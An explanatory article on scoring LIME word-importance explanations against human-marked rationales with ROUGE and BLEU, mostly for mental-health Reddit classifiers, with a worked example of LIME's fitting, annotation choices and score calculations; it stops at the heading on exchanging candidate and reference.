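# Scoring LIME explanations against human-marked text with ROUGE and BLEU, and what such scores can show

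## What is compared with what, and why

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains individual decisions of a machine-learning classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it to work with any classifier (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). When the input is a text, LIME's explanation is a short list of the words that most influenced the decision. Some researchers grade that list by comparing it with passages that people marked as evidence in the same text, and they report the match as a ROUGE or BLEU score. ROUGE comes from the evaluation of automatic summaries and BLEU from the evaluation of machine translation. Researchers score LIME this way mainly in studies of social media posts about mental health.

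### The classifier and the attribution

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed set, which it learns to do from texts that people have already labelled. It outputs a probability for each label, and the label with the highest probability is its decision. *WellXplain* (Garg, 2023) sorts Reddit posts by the side of well-being they touch on. In its example, a classifier might return 0.08 for physical, 0.05 for intellectual and vocational, 0.75 for social, and 0.12 for spiritual and emotional for a post whose writer feels isolated and lonely, so the decision is "social". When there are only two labels, one probability is enough. *LonXplain* (Garg, Saxena and colleagues, 2023) trains classifiers to decide whether a post shows loneliness, and prints one post for which the classifier put the probability of loneliness at 0.96.

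An attribution explains a single prediction, such as an output of 0.96, by giving each input word a number for its influence on that prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a row of numbers, a = (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the estimated importance of the i-th word to the prediction. Strictly, the numbers belong to tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that the model takes in. The numbers can be positive or negative. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical model that predicts flu from a patient's notes, where "sneeze" and "headache" count towards the prediction and "no fatigue" counts against it.

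An attribution applies to one prediction on one text, so the same word can have a large weight in one post and almost none in the next. The weights are estimates, and different methods can give different weights for the same prediction. LIME estimates them by deleting words at random, recording the classifier's output and fitting a simple linear model to the results. Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of words in the explanation because nobody can take in hundreds of weights at once. The word list consists of the k highest-weighted words that a researcher keeps from a LIME attribution.

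### The cue

The other side of the comparison is the cue, a word or passage that human annotators marked as evidence for a label. Many papers use the term "rationale" instead. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which gathered seven datasets with such marks into one benchmark, uses it for snippets that support an output. Other papers use "explanation", "text span" or "textual cue" to mean much the same.

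Cues in this field tend to be short. In *LonXplain*, a post that shows loneliness averages about 135 words and its cue about four. One of the cues is "feeling alone and lonely".

Annotators work from the post and the task, without seeing what the classifier did. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, asked experts to highlight the words without which a reader could not recognise an article's topic. The experts saw no machine explanations, so one set of marks can be used to check any number of explanation methods. The classifier is usually trained on the labels alone, without the marked cues. Kshirsagar, Morris and Bowman (2017), in *Detecting and Explaining Crisis*, give the practical reason: deciding whether a message shows someone in crisis is quick, but finding and highlighting the phrase that shows it is slow, so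 they collected phrases only for a small test set.

### Why anyone checks one against the other

A classifier can give correct answers for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of messages not used in training. LIME's explanation of one decision listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern specific to this collection that would not help it classify messages from other sources.

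In that case a person found the problem by reading the list. With human-marked cues, a researcher can run a similar check over hundreds of texts without reading each list. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) recommends human-marked reasons as a way to uncover crude patterns, because the patterns a classifier learns serve its training objective and need not match a human interpretation of the task. Garg gives an example from Reddit. The word "work" often points to the vocational side of well-being, but when someone posts that they have no friends to talk to outside work, a classifier should give more weight to "friends".

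Explanations also matter to the people who have to act on the output. Kshirsagar and colleagues had crisis services in mind, where a message from someone about to take an overdose calls for a different response from a message about self-image and eating. A responder can sort messages faster if the software highlights the reason for the alarm, provided the responder would recognise the highlighted passage as a reason.

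Researchers also use human marks to grade the explanation method itself. Mohseni and Ragan compared LIME's explanations of image classifications with outlines that participants had drawn around the important part of each picture. LIME highlighted a good deal outside the outlines. They counted this against LIME, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues had counted the irrelevant words in the newsgroup case against the classifier. A mismatch between machine and human marks may therefore reflect a fault in the explanation method or in the classifier.

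### An invented example, and the steps of the procedure

In this invented example, the post is "my friends are out tonight and i feel alone and lonely again", and its label is loneliness. The annotators marked "feel alone and lonely" as the cue. LIME's word list, in order of weight, is lonely, alone, friends, feel, i.

A researcher who wants to score the word list goes through five steps.

1. Obtain the attribution. The researcher runs the trained classifier on the post and then runs LIME on the resulting prediction, which yields weights for the words of the post.
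2. Cut the attribution to a word list. Here the researcher keeps the five words with the highest weights, so k = 5.
3. Obtain the cue. Usually the dataset already contains it; otherwise annotators have to mark the post.
4. Compute the overlap. The word list is the candidate, meaning the text under scrutiny, and the cue is the reference, the text that serves as the standard. Three of the candidate's five words (lonely, alone, feel) occur in the reference. "Friends" and "i" do not, and the candidate lacks the reference's "and". ROUGE and BLEU turn counts of this kind into numbers between 0 and 1.
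5. Interpret the result. The researcher averages the scores over many posts and decides what a high or low average means.

Marking the cue takes judgement even in this small case. "Friends" lowers the word list's score because it lies outside the cue, but another annotator might well have included it. For a different post in *LonXplain*, Garg and colleagues include the word in the cue, "my friends are out partying".

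### Plausibility and faithfulness

To interpret a score, we need to know which quality of an explanation it measures. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the distinction between two such qualities, and most later work follows it.

Plausibility is how closely an explanation matches what people consider good evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg describe it as how convincing the explanation is to humans. Anyone who can read the post can judge it. For example, "lonely" and "alone" are plausible grounds for the label loneliness, but "tonight" is not.

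Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. If a badly trained classifier had relied on "tonight", a faithful explanation would have to list "tonight", even if that looks odd. Reading the post doesn't help to judge faithfulness, which depends on what the classifier used.

People's own explanations can also be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a colleague turns down a dinner invitation and says she has an early start. The reason is plausible, because early starts do keep people at home. But it is unfaithful if she declined because she dislikes the host, even if she believes the reason she gave. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered.

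An overlap score measures agreement with people, which the literature fairly consistently treats as a matter of plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues use agreement with human marks to assess plausibility and use separate measures for faithfulness. Sun calls such agreement a common proxy for plausibility. "Proxy" seems the right word, because a reader may find a word list convincing even where the annotators marked something else. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) goes further and defines plausibility as alignment with human annotations. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026), which tests LIME among other attribution methods, lists overlap with human marks under plausibility and the fall in the classifier's prediction under faithfulness.

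Jacovi and Goldberg complained in 2020 that most papers did not name the criterion they were evaluating. Garg puts the comparison of LIME with human marks under the heading "Reliability/ Explainability Analysis", so readers have to work out which quality a ROUGE score is meant to measure.

### Where the practice comes from

In 2017, Kshirsagar and colleagues published an early study that scored LIME explanations with ROUGE, using messages from Koko, an anonymous peer-support network. They used the words LIME ranked highest to pick out a phrase from a message, then scored that phrase with ROUGE against the phrase an annotator had marked.

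Several datasets of Reddit posts on mental health followed in 2023. *LonXplain* covers loneliness. *An Annotated Dataset for Explainable Interpersonal Risk Factors of Mental Disturbance* (Garg, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2023) covers the feelings of not belonging and of being a burden, which a psychological theory links to suicidal desire. Both papers score LIME with ROUGE. *WellXplain* adds BLEU, and it cites *Explaining Models of Mental Health via Clinically Grounded Auxiliary Tasks* (Zirikly and Dredze, 2022) for the comparison of LIME's explanations with human ones. Zirikly and Dredze sought more meaningful explanations of a depression classifier by having it also predict the categories of a clinical questionnaire. *Reliability Analysis of Psychological Concept Extraction and Classification in User-penned Text* (Garg, Sathvik and colleagues, 2024) uses both scores again, with posts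 about low self-esteem. Muskan Garg is the first author of all four Reddit papers, so their agreement on method is weaker evidence of a general convention than agreement among four unrelated papers would be.

Checking explanations against human-marked text is still done today, and is much more common than using ROUGE and BLEU to do it. *LIME-LLM* (2026) tests a new variant of LIME on texts in which annotators marked the relevant words. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) applies the same idea to explanations that language models write in prose, checking whether they contain the passages experts marked.

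ROUGE and BLEU were convenient to borrow because software for both already existed; Chin-Yew Lin had published ROUGE in 2004 as a package for evaluating summaries. Each score also reduces a comparison to a single number, so a researcher can quickly rank a dozen classifiers in a table. Both scores grade one text against another that serves as the standard, and a word list and a cue roughly fit those roles. Garg also argues that the two scores complement each other, since ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the candidate, while BLEU mainly measures how much of the candidate appears in the reference.

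ROUGE and BLEU suited the task Kshirsagar and colleagues had set. They wanted a coherent, concise piece of the message, which is close to a very short summary, and they compared one phrase with another. The scores suit the invented example less well. The marked text, "feel alone and lonely", is a phrase with its own word order, but LIME's output, "lonely, alone, friends, feel, i", is a list ranked by weight. A researcher has to decide how to turn that list into a text before applying either score.

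## Preparing the two texts: LIME's word list and the annotators' marks

Turning LIME's weights into a text and collecting the annotators' marks each require several choices. Most of these can change the score even if the classifier stays the same.

### How LIME arrives at its weights

The post in the invented example, "my friends are out tonight and i feel alone and lonely again", has twelve words, eleven of them distinct because "and" occurs twice. LIME works in four steps.

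1. Delete words at random. LIME draws a number between 1 and 11, picks that many distinct words and deletes them. It repeats this thousands of times, and each shortened text is one sample.
2. Query the classifier. Each sample gets a probability of loneliness.
3. Weight the samples by closeness. A text with one word missing is closer to the original post than a text with ten words missing, so it counts for more.
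4. Fit a linear model. LIME looks for one number per word such that the numbers of the words present add up to roughly the classifier's probability. These numbers are the attribution.

The table shows the original post and three possible samples. The probabilities are invented, but the closeness weights are calculated with the formula in LIME's software.

| Deleted words | Text sent to the classifier | Probability of loneliness | Closeness weight |
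|---|---|---|---|
| none | my friends are out tonight and i feel alone and lonely again | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| tonight | my friends are out and i feel alone and lonely again | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| my, lonely, again | friends are out tonight and i feel alone and | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| and, i, feel, alone, lonely, again | my friends are out tonight | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The samples are often broken sentences, like the one that ends in "alone and". *LIME-LLM* probes the classifier with fluent variants of the text instead.

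Ribeiro and colleagues write the fitting step as a minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all samples. The symbols have the following meanings.

- x is the original post and ξ(x) its explanation.
- f is the classifier, and f(z) is the probability it gives to the label in question for the sample z.
- z′ is the same sample written as a row of ones and zeros, with 1 for each distinct word that is present and 0 for each deleted word.
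- g is a simple model from a family G. For texts, G contains linear models, so g(z′) = w · z′ adds up the weights w of the words present.
- πₓ(z) is the closeness weight, exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance (for texts, the cosine distance) and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as more words go missing.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. It is zero if at most K words have a weight other than zero, and infinite otherwise.

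Suppose the fit gives "lonely" a weight of 0.34, "alone" 0.27, "friends" 0.09, "feel" 0.06, "i" 0.04, "again" 0.02, "my" and "and" 0.01 each, "are" 0, "tonight" −0.03 and "out" −0.11, plus a constant of 0.22. For the sample without "my", "lonely" and "again", the linear model predicts 0.55. The classifier returned 0.58, so this sample adds 0.84 × 0.03², or about 0.0008, to the sum. LIME chooses the weights that make the sum as small as possible.

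Because of the penalty, an exact solution would require searching every possible set of K words. Ribeiro and colleagues instead select K words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fit the weights of those words by least squares.

### The defaults in the software

Most researchers run LIME through the Python package lime, whose documentation lists the settings for texts.

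| Setting | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| num_samples | 5,000 | number of samples |
| num_features | 10 | the cap K on the number of words |
| labels | (1,) | explain the class numbered 1, counting from 0 |
| bow | True | delete every occurrence of a word at once |
| split_expression | \W+ | split the text at anything other than letters, digits and underscores |
| kernel_width | 25 | how quickly closeness weights fall |
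| feature_selection | auto | depends on num_features |
| random_state | None | no fixed starting point for the random draws |

The package uses the lasso to select words only if the user asks for it. By default, if num_features is 6 or less, it uses forward selection, which adds words to the model one at a time. Above 6, it fits all the words together and keeps those with the largest weights, whether positive or negative. A researcher who requests five words may therefore get a different list from one who requests ten and keeps the top five.

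The split rule affects contractions. "Don't" becomes "don" and "t", so a word list can contain fragments that no annotator would mark separately.

### What theory establishes about the weights

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out which values LIME's weights approach as the number of samples grows. They studied the default text version, without its word-selection step, on classifiers that take TF-IDF scores as input. A word's TF-IDF score is high if the word is frequent in the text and rare in the collection.

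They prove that the weights settle around fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings. When the closeness weights are nearly equal, a word's weight is, up to a constant factor, the classifier's average output over the samples that contain the word, minus the typical value of that average for the other words. So "lonely" gets a large weight if samples with "lonely" score well above samples chosen for containing some other word.

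LIME gives sensible weights for simple classifiers. If the classifier only checks whether one word is present, that word gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0. If it requires several words together, those words get equal, large weights and the rest get weights near zero. If the classifier is linear, a word's weight is about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its TF-IDF score.

A word's weight for the sum of two classifiers is also the sum of its weights for each classifier. When the only labels are "lonely" and "not lonely", the probability of "not lonely" is 1 minus the probability of "lonely". The constant 1 adds nothing to any word's weight, so each word's weights for the two labels are equal in size and opposite in sign.

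The proof gives a much weaker bound on how many samples LIME needs. The bound grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and very steeply as the kernel narrows. For the eleven distinct words of the running example and the default kernel, it exceeds 10⁷⁸ samples, even without the constant factors. In practice, far fewer are enough for simple classifiers. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 samples on a Yelp review of 35 distinct words, and the weights stayed close to the predicted values.

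The kernel width matters too, and they know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the word "came" has a negative weight at a narrow width and a positive one at the default. A researcher who drops words with negative weights would keep "came" at the default width and discard it at the narrow one, even though the classifier is the same.

These exact results cover decision rules and linear models. Most recent classifiers of social media posts are neural networks that respond to word order and combinations of words, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fail to describe a highly non-linear classifier even on texts close to the one being explained. The package returns a measure of fit (R²) with each explanation, so a researcher can at least see where the linear model fits poorly.

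### How much the word list changes between runs

Because LIME deletes words at random, two runs on the same post can return different lists. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as fairly robust to sampling noise. Later tests have had mixed results.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on individual newsgroup messages. For one message about cryptography, every run picked the same three words, "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For a message from the task of telling Christianity from atheism, they recorded six words per run, and the words varied between runs. Stability therefore depends on the text, so checking one or two posts gives little evidence about a whole test set.

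In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) varied only the number of samples LIME used, from 1,000 to 7,000, and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% and 84% on two collections of texts and 71.5% on IMDB film reviews. Similarity was lower for longer texts. Differences shrank as the number of samples rose, and Burger and colleagues argue that earlier work with only 500 samples greatly overstated the instability.

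Results on short review sentences are a poor guide to Reddit posts, because the number of possible shortened versions doubles with each distinct word. A post with eleven distinct words has only 2,048 versions (2¹¹, counting the original), so 5,000 samples cover most of them. A Reddit post of 135 words might have 80 distinct ones, which allows about 10²⁴ versions, far more than 5,000 samples can cover.

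The worst figures come from images. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, compared the 20 most important image regions across ten runs. Even with over 2,000 samples, the Jaccard index (the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in the two lists combined) was about 0.4, so two lists of 20 shared about 11 regions. They attribute the low overlap to closeness weights that are practically zero for most samples. A sample with 10 of 20 regions hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰.

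That cause does not apply to the default text version. Under Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for texts, a sample with half its words deleted still has a weight of 0.5. Tan and colleagues also tested 100 IMDB reviews. Their stabilised variant gave more consistent lists than LIME there too, but the gain was largest at narrow kernel widths.

Setting random_state makes a run repeatable, but it only fixes one of the possible lists. To measure how much the list depends on chance, a researcher has to run LIME with several seeds and report the spread of the scores. This takes little compute compared with training the classifier, and it matters most when two classifiers' scores differ by only a point or two.

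### From weights to a word list

The weights for the running example allow several word lists, depending on the choices a researcher makes.

| Choice | Word list |
|---|---|
| five highest weights, in order of weight | lonely, alone, friends, feel, i |
| the same five, in the order of the post | friends, i, feel, alone, lonely |
| five largest weights, ignoring the sign | lonely, alone, out, friends, feel |
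| as many words as the cue has (four) | lonely, alone, friends, feel |
| five highest weights, leaving out "i", "my", "and" and "are" | lonely, alone, friends, feel, again |
| ten largest weights, ignoring the sign | lonely, alone, out, friends, feel, i, tonight, again, my, and |

The number of words k has no natural value. Ribeiro and colleagues kept it constant and left other values to future work. The default of ten covers all but one of the distinct words in this short post, but only a small part of a 135-word post. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023), which compares attributions with human marks on review sentences, sets k for each text to the number of words that people marked. This makes the two word lists equal in length, but it gives the attribution method information from the annotators that it would not have in use. Garg and colleagues, in their dataset on interpersonal risk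 factors, mention only "top keywords" and note that LIME's output contained superfluous words. A smaller k would have removed some of these.

Words with negative weights usually do not belong in the list, because annotators mark evidence for a label, and "out", at −0.11, lowers the probability of loneliness. The package sorts words by the absolute size of their weights, so a researcher who copies the first five includes "out", which ranks third. The output shows each weight's sign, so one line of code can remove the negative words.

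LIME explains class 1 by default. With two labels, that is normally the class of interest, such as loneliness, but with four it can be the wrong class. If a researcher numbers the well-being classes of *WellXplain* from 0 in the order physical, intellectual and vocational, social, and spiritual and emotional, the default explains "intellectual and vocational" for every post, including those that the classifier labels "social".

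Misclassified posts are harder to handle. Suppose annotators labelled a post as lonely and marked a cue, but the classifier gives loneliness a probability of only 0.3. An explanation of the classifier's decision lists the words that lowered the loneliness score, and these will rarely match a cue marked as evidence for loneliness. An explanation of the annotators' label lists the words that raised that score, though not enough to change the decision. This list can be compared with the cue, but it doesn't explain the classifier's decision. A third option is to score only correctly classified posts, but then classifiers that make different errors are scored on different test sets.

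Stop words are very common words, such as "a", "as" and "me", that many programs remove before comparing texts. Kshirsagar and colleagues preferred content words for their explanations. Cues, however, are passages of ordinary language and contain many stop words. In "See me as a burden", a cue from the interpersonal dataset, three of the five words are stop words. If a researcher removes stop words only from LIME's list, the list can't fully match such a cue. Removing them from both texts avoids this problem but also discards words like "not" and "no", which may reverse the meaning of a post.

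By default, LIME gives a repeated word a single weight because it deletes all the word's occurrences together. In the running example, one "and" lies inside the cue and the other outside, but both get the same weight. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, point out that for a classifier that only checks which words are present, LIME's weights do not depend on how often a word occurs. A single weight per word is right for such a classifier. For one that uses word order, the documented option bow=False gives each occurrence its own weight and replaces hidden words with a placeholder instead of deleting them.

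Many neural classifiers split rare words into pieces, so "loneliness" might become "lone" and "liness". LIME deletes whole words before the classifier splits the text, so its list contains whole words. Researchers who use an explanation method that works on pieces first have to merge the pieces into words, for instance by adding up their weights. LIME can also work on pieces, as in ferret, a library that wraps the LIME package for transformer models and has a setting for how to mask tokens.

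However the researcher prepares it, the word list carries less information than the attribution. "Lonely", with a weight of 0.34, counts the same as "i", with a weight of 0.04. The list also omits the signs of the weights, and it loses the words' positions unless the researcher restores them. Sorting by position puts "feel" directly before "alone", as in the cue, which matters for scores that count pairs of neighbouring words.

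Kshirsagar and colleagues turned LIME's word list into a phrase before scoring it. They treated the top k words as seeds and chose the sentence with the most seeds. They then used a parser to find which words in the sentence depend on which, and took the seed highest in that structure, moving up to the word it depends on if the seed was not a verb. That word and everything that depends on it form an unbroken phrase. For one message the annotated phrase was "suicidal thoughts", and the seeds from their neural classifier led to that phrase. The seeds from a simpler classifier led to a whole sentence about coming changes. The result is a proper text for ROUGE, but the score also depends on the parser and on the rule for growing the phrase. Kshirsagar and colleagues noticed that the phrases often contained more than necessary.

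### What annotators mark

The cue depends on the question that the annotators had to answer, and studies have asked quite different ones.

Some annotation instructions ask only for enough evidence to support the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues define human marks this way, so the marks may leave out other relevant text. An annotator who finds one clear passage in a long review can stop there. If the classifier relied on an equally good passage further down, the words LIME lists from that passage count as errors. For this reason, DeYoung and colleagues collected additional marks of all the evidence for part of their benchmark.

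Others ask for all the evidence from the start. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), annotators marked every word they thought was evidence for their label. They had chosen that label themselves, whereas in most datasets it is prescribed. This avoids asking people to justify a label they disagree with, but a researcher then has to check that the marks were made for the same label LIME explains.

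Kshirsagar and colleagues asked annotators for the one phrase that best identifies why a message shows a crisis, so a second good phrase in the same message stays unmarked. Mohseni and Ragan had their experts look for words whose removal would hide the topic. This instruction comes closest to what LIME tests by deleting words.

The task can impose further rules. In e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence if the two contradicted each other, but could mark words only in the second sentence if the pair was neutral. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) reports that annotators of e-SNLI and of a commonsense question dataset also wrote an explanation using the words they had highlighted. Annotators who know they must use their highlighted words in an explanation may well choose different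 words from those who only highlight.

Annotators also mark units of different sizes. In most datasets in the benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues, they marked whole sentences, but in the film reviews they marked shorter passages, and in e-SNLI they marked single words. A marked sentence of twenty words contains many words that LIME would give no weight, so a list of five words cannot cover it.

Even a short cue can be impossible to match exactly. In the interpersonal dataset, one post contains "socially awkward loser", but its cue reads "Social awkward". LIME lists only words from the post, so "social" cannot appear in its list. Reducing words to their stems before the comparison would solve this case.

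### One annotator, several, or a group

When several people mark the same text, somebody has to combine their marks. Suppose three annotators mark the running example separately. Ana marks "feel alone and lonely", Ben marks "alone" and "lonely", and Cleo marks "friends are out" and "alone and lonely".

*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* uses a majority vote on each word. Here that leaves "alone and lonely", which contains two of the five words on LIME's list. Keeping every word that anyone marked gives "friends are out" and "feel alone and lonely", which contain four of the five. Mohseni and Ragan add up the marks, so words marked by more people count for more. This preserves the disagreement between annotators, but ROUGE and BLEU in their ordinary form cannot handle weights.

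Garg and colleagues had three students agree as a group on a final list of passages. Discussion can remove careless mistakes, but it leaves no record of what each student would have marked alone, so their agreement can't be measured in the ordinary way.

### Measuring agreement, and what it implies for scores

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of words on which two annotators made the same decision. Ana and Ben differ only on "feel" and the second "and", so they agree on ten of twelve words, or 83%. If they made the same marks in a 135-word post, they would agree on 98.5% of the words, because both would have left most of the post unmarked.

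Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each person had marked as many words as they did but chosen them at random. For Ana and Ben, pₑ is 0.61 and kappa is 0.57. Researchers also use F1, which is twice the number of words that both people marked, divided by the sum of the numbers each marked. For Ana and Ben, it is 2 × 2/(4 + 2), or 0.67. F1 ignores the words that both left unmarked, so it stays at 0.67 in the longer post.

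DeYoung and colleagues report annotator agreement for six of their datasets, with kappa from 0.62 to 0.85 and F1 from 0.62 to 0.87. For three of the datasets, they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own vote. This makes agreement look higher than a comparison between two independent people would.

Another approach is to ask people whether they agree with a passage that is already marked. Garg and colleagues report agreement this way, with categories from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and it exceeds 80% when there are two categories. This figure shows that the passages are acceptable, but it cannot be compared with an overlap score, because Ana might accept Ben's "alone" and "lonely" even if she would have marked four words herself.

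People do not fully agree with themselves either. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) had three annotators mark three texts again several weeks later to measure how consistent each of them was. Three texts give only a rough estimate, but few studies collect one at all. How the evidence is collected also matters. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* also recorded where readers looked. On film review sentences, the kappa between gaze and human marks was 0.31, while the kappa between human marks and a model's attributions, which came from a method other than LIME, was 0.46. Human marks evidently capture what people select when asked for evidence, which is not the same as what they look at while reading.

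All this limits the score that a good explanation can reach. If LIME returned exactly the words that Ana would mark, and the dataset contained Ben's marks, the F1 would be 0.67. That score would be as good as a second person's, so the shortfall from 1 would not be evidence of a fault in the explanation. A reader cannot tell whether a score of 0.4 is poor or close to the best one could expect without a human agreement score for the same texts, computed with the same measure.

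An explanation method can score higher than the typical annotator without being better at finding evidence. The three annotators agree with each other at an average F1 of 0.59, but a list consisting of "alone and lonely" would average 0.77 against them, because it contains what they have in common and leaves out their individual preferences. High agreement also does not show that the marked words would be enough for a classifier. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) treats that as an open question.

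### Posts without a cue

Many posts have no cue, because they do not show what the annotators were looking for. The interpersonal dataset marks these posts with a dash instead of a passage, and Garg and colleagues score only the posts where the risk factor is present. Kshirsagar and colleagues likewise collected phrases only for messages labelled as a crisis. This is reasonable, since it is hard to say which words of a post show that its writer is *not* lonely. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* similarly lets annotators call a sentence neutral, so that they do not have to mark evidence they do not see.

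In other posts the label is right but no short passage shows it. In one example from Garg and colleagues, someone learns from Snapchat that close friends are at a party without them, and spends New Year's Eve on a voice chat, muting the microphone to cry. The post never uses a word like "lonely". The whole situation is the evidence, and a cue of three or four words can include only part of it.

Leaving out posts without a cue excludes every false alarm from the average score. When a classifier wrongly flags a post as lonely, LIME still returns a list of words that could show what caused the error, but there is no cue to compare the list with.

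## Computing ROUGE and BLEU on a word list

In the running example, the candidate is LIME's word list, "lonely, alone, friends, feel, i", and the reference is the cue "feel alone and lonely". The list's score ranges from 0 to 0.67, depending on the variant of ROUGE or BLEU and the order of the words.

### What each score was built for

Lin designed ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) to save some of the human work of judging automatic summaries. It measures how much of a person's summary of a document reappears in a program's summary of the same document. This measure, recall, suited the evaluation campaigns of the time because they limited the length of summaries, so a program couldn't raise its score by writing more. When Lin's 2004 paper compared the scores with human judgements, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L worked well on ordinary summaries of single documents. ROUGE-1 and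 ROUGE-L worked well on very short summaries that resembled headlines, though most headlines are longer than a four-word cue.

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed BLEU, the Bilingual Evaluation Understudy, to score machine translations. They based it on precision because a sentence usually has several good translations and a program needs to produce only one. Matches of single words indicate that a translation uses the right vocabulary, and matches of longer runs of words indicate fluency, which a word list doesn't have. They intended BLEU to score a whole test collection, where errors in judging single sentences average out.

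### ROUGE on the running example

ROUGE-N counts the n-grams that the two texts share. If an n-gram occurs several times, it counts as often as it occurs in the text that has fewer copies of it. With mₙ for this count,

precision = mₙ / (number of n-grams in the candidate)

recall = mₙ / (number of n-grams in the reference)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Lin defined ROUGE-N as recall alone. Current software returns all three numbers.

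For ROUGE-1, the n-grams are single words. The list and the cue share "lonely", "alone" and "feel", so m₁ = 3. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and F1 is 0.67. With k words in the list and L words in the cue, F1 simplifies to 2m₁/(k + L), which is 6/9 here.

ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The cue contains "feel alone", "alone and" and "and lonely". The list, ordered by weight, contains "lonely alone", "alone friends", "friends feel" and "feel i". None of these occurs in the cue, so ROUGE-2 is 0.

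ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. Its length replaces mₙ in the formulas, which divide it by the number of words in each text. Sorted by weight, the list has "lonely", then "alone", then "feel", and the cue has them in reverse order. The longest common subsequence is therefore a single word, so ROUGE-L has a precision of 1/5, a recall of 1/4 and an F1 of 0.22.

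### BLEU on the running example

BLEU starts from the same matches. Its precision for n-grams of length n is

pₙ = (clipped matches of length n) / (number of n-grams of length n in the candidate)

"Clipped" means that an n-gram's matches are capped at the number of times it occurs in the reference. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a candidate that consists of "the" seven times and the reference "The cat is on the mat". Clipping lowers the precision from 7/7 to 2/7, because "the" occurs only twice in the reference.

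BLEU-N combines the precisions for lengths 1 to N in a geometric mean and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU-N = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c < r

Here c is the length of the candidate and r is the length of the reference. The penalty takes the place of a recall term, because a one-word translation has perfect precision if that word appears in the reference.

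The word list is longer than the cue (5 words against 4), so BP = 1 and BLEU-1 is 3/5, or 0.60. When the words are listed in order of weight, the bigram precision p₂ is 0. BLEU-2 and BLEU-4 are then also 0, because both use a geometric mean that includes p₂, and a geometric mean is 0 if any of its factors is 0.

Clipping rarely affects a LIME list, because LIME lists each word once by default. The matching rule matters more when the cue repeats a word. One cue in *WellXplain*, "no ambition, no motivation, no desires, dreams, will to live", has ten words, three of them "no". A list with one entry per word can match only eight of the ten, so recall cannot exceed 0.8 even if LIME picks every word of the cue.

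### The same words in another order

Sorting the list by position in the post gives "friends, i, feel, alone, lonely". The pair "feel alone" now occurs in both texts, and "feel", "alone" and "lonely" form a common subsequence of three words.

| Score | In order of weight | In the order of the post |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
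| BLEU-2 | 0 | 0.39 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns use the same classifier, attribution and five chosen words. ROUGE-L triples because the words are sorted into the order in which they appear in the post. When they are listed by weight, ROUGE-L measures whether the most influential words happen to come first in the post, which has no bearing on the quality of an explanation.

The effect is large enough to reverse a comparison. The list "my, out, i, feel, alone", sorted by position, contains only two words of the cue but has a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.44. LIME's list contains three words of the cue but scores 0.22 when sorted by weight.

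Even after sorting by position, some word pairs don't match the cue. LIME's list lacks "and", so "alone" and "lonely" are adjacent in the list but not in the cue. ROUGE-2 can reach 1 only if LIME also selects the small connecting words, which rarely influence a classifier much. BLEU-4 is above 0 only if the list contains a run of four words from the cue. Because the cue is four words long, the list has to contain all of it without a gap.

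Joining a cue's separate passages into one text also creates artificial word pairs. Another cue in *WellXplain* consists of "face is fat", "acne is ugly" and "teeth are yellow". The joined text contains the pair "fat acne", which a word list can match even though the two words are never next to each other in the post.

### Exchanging candidate and reference

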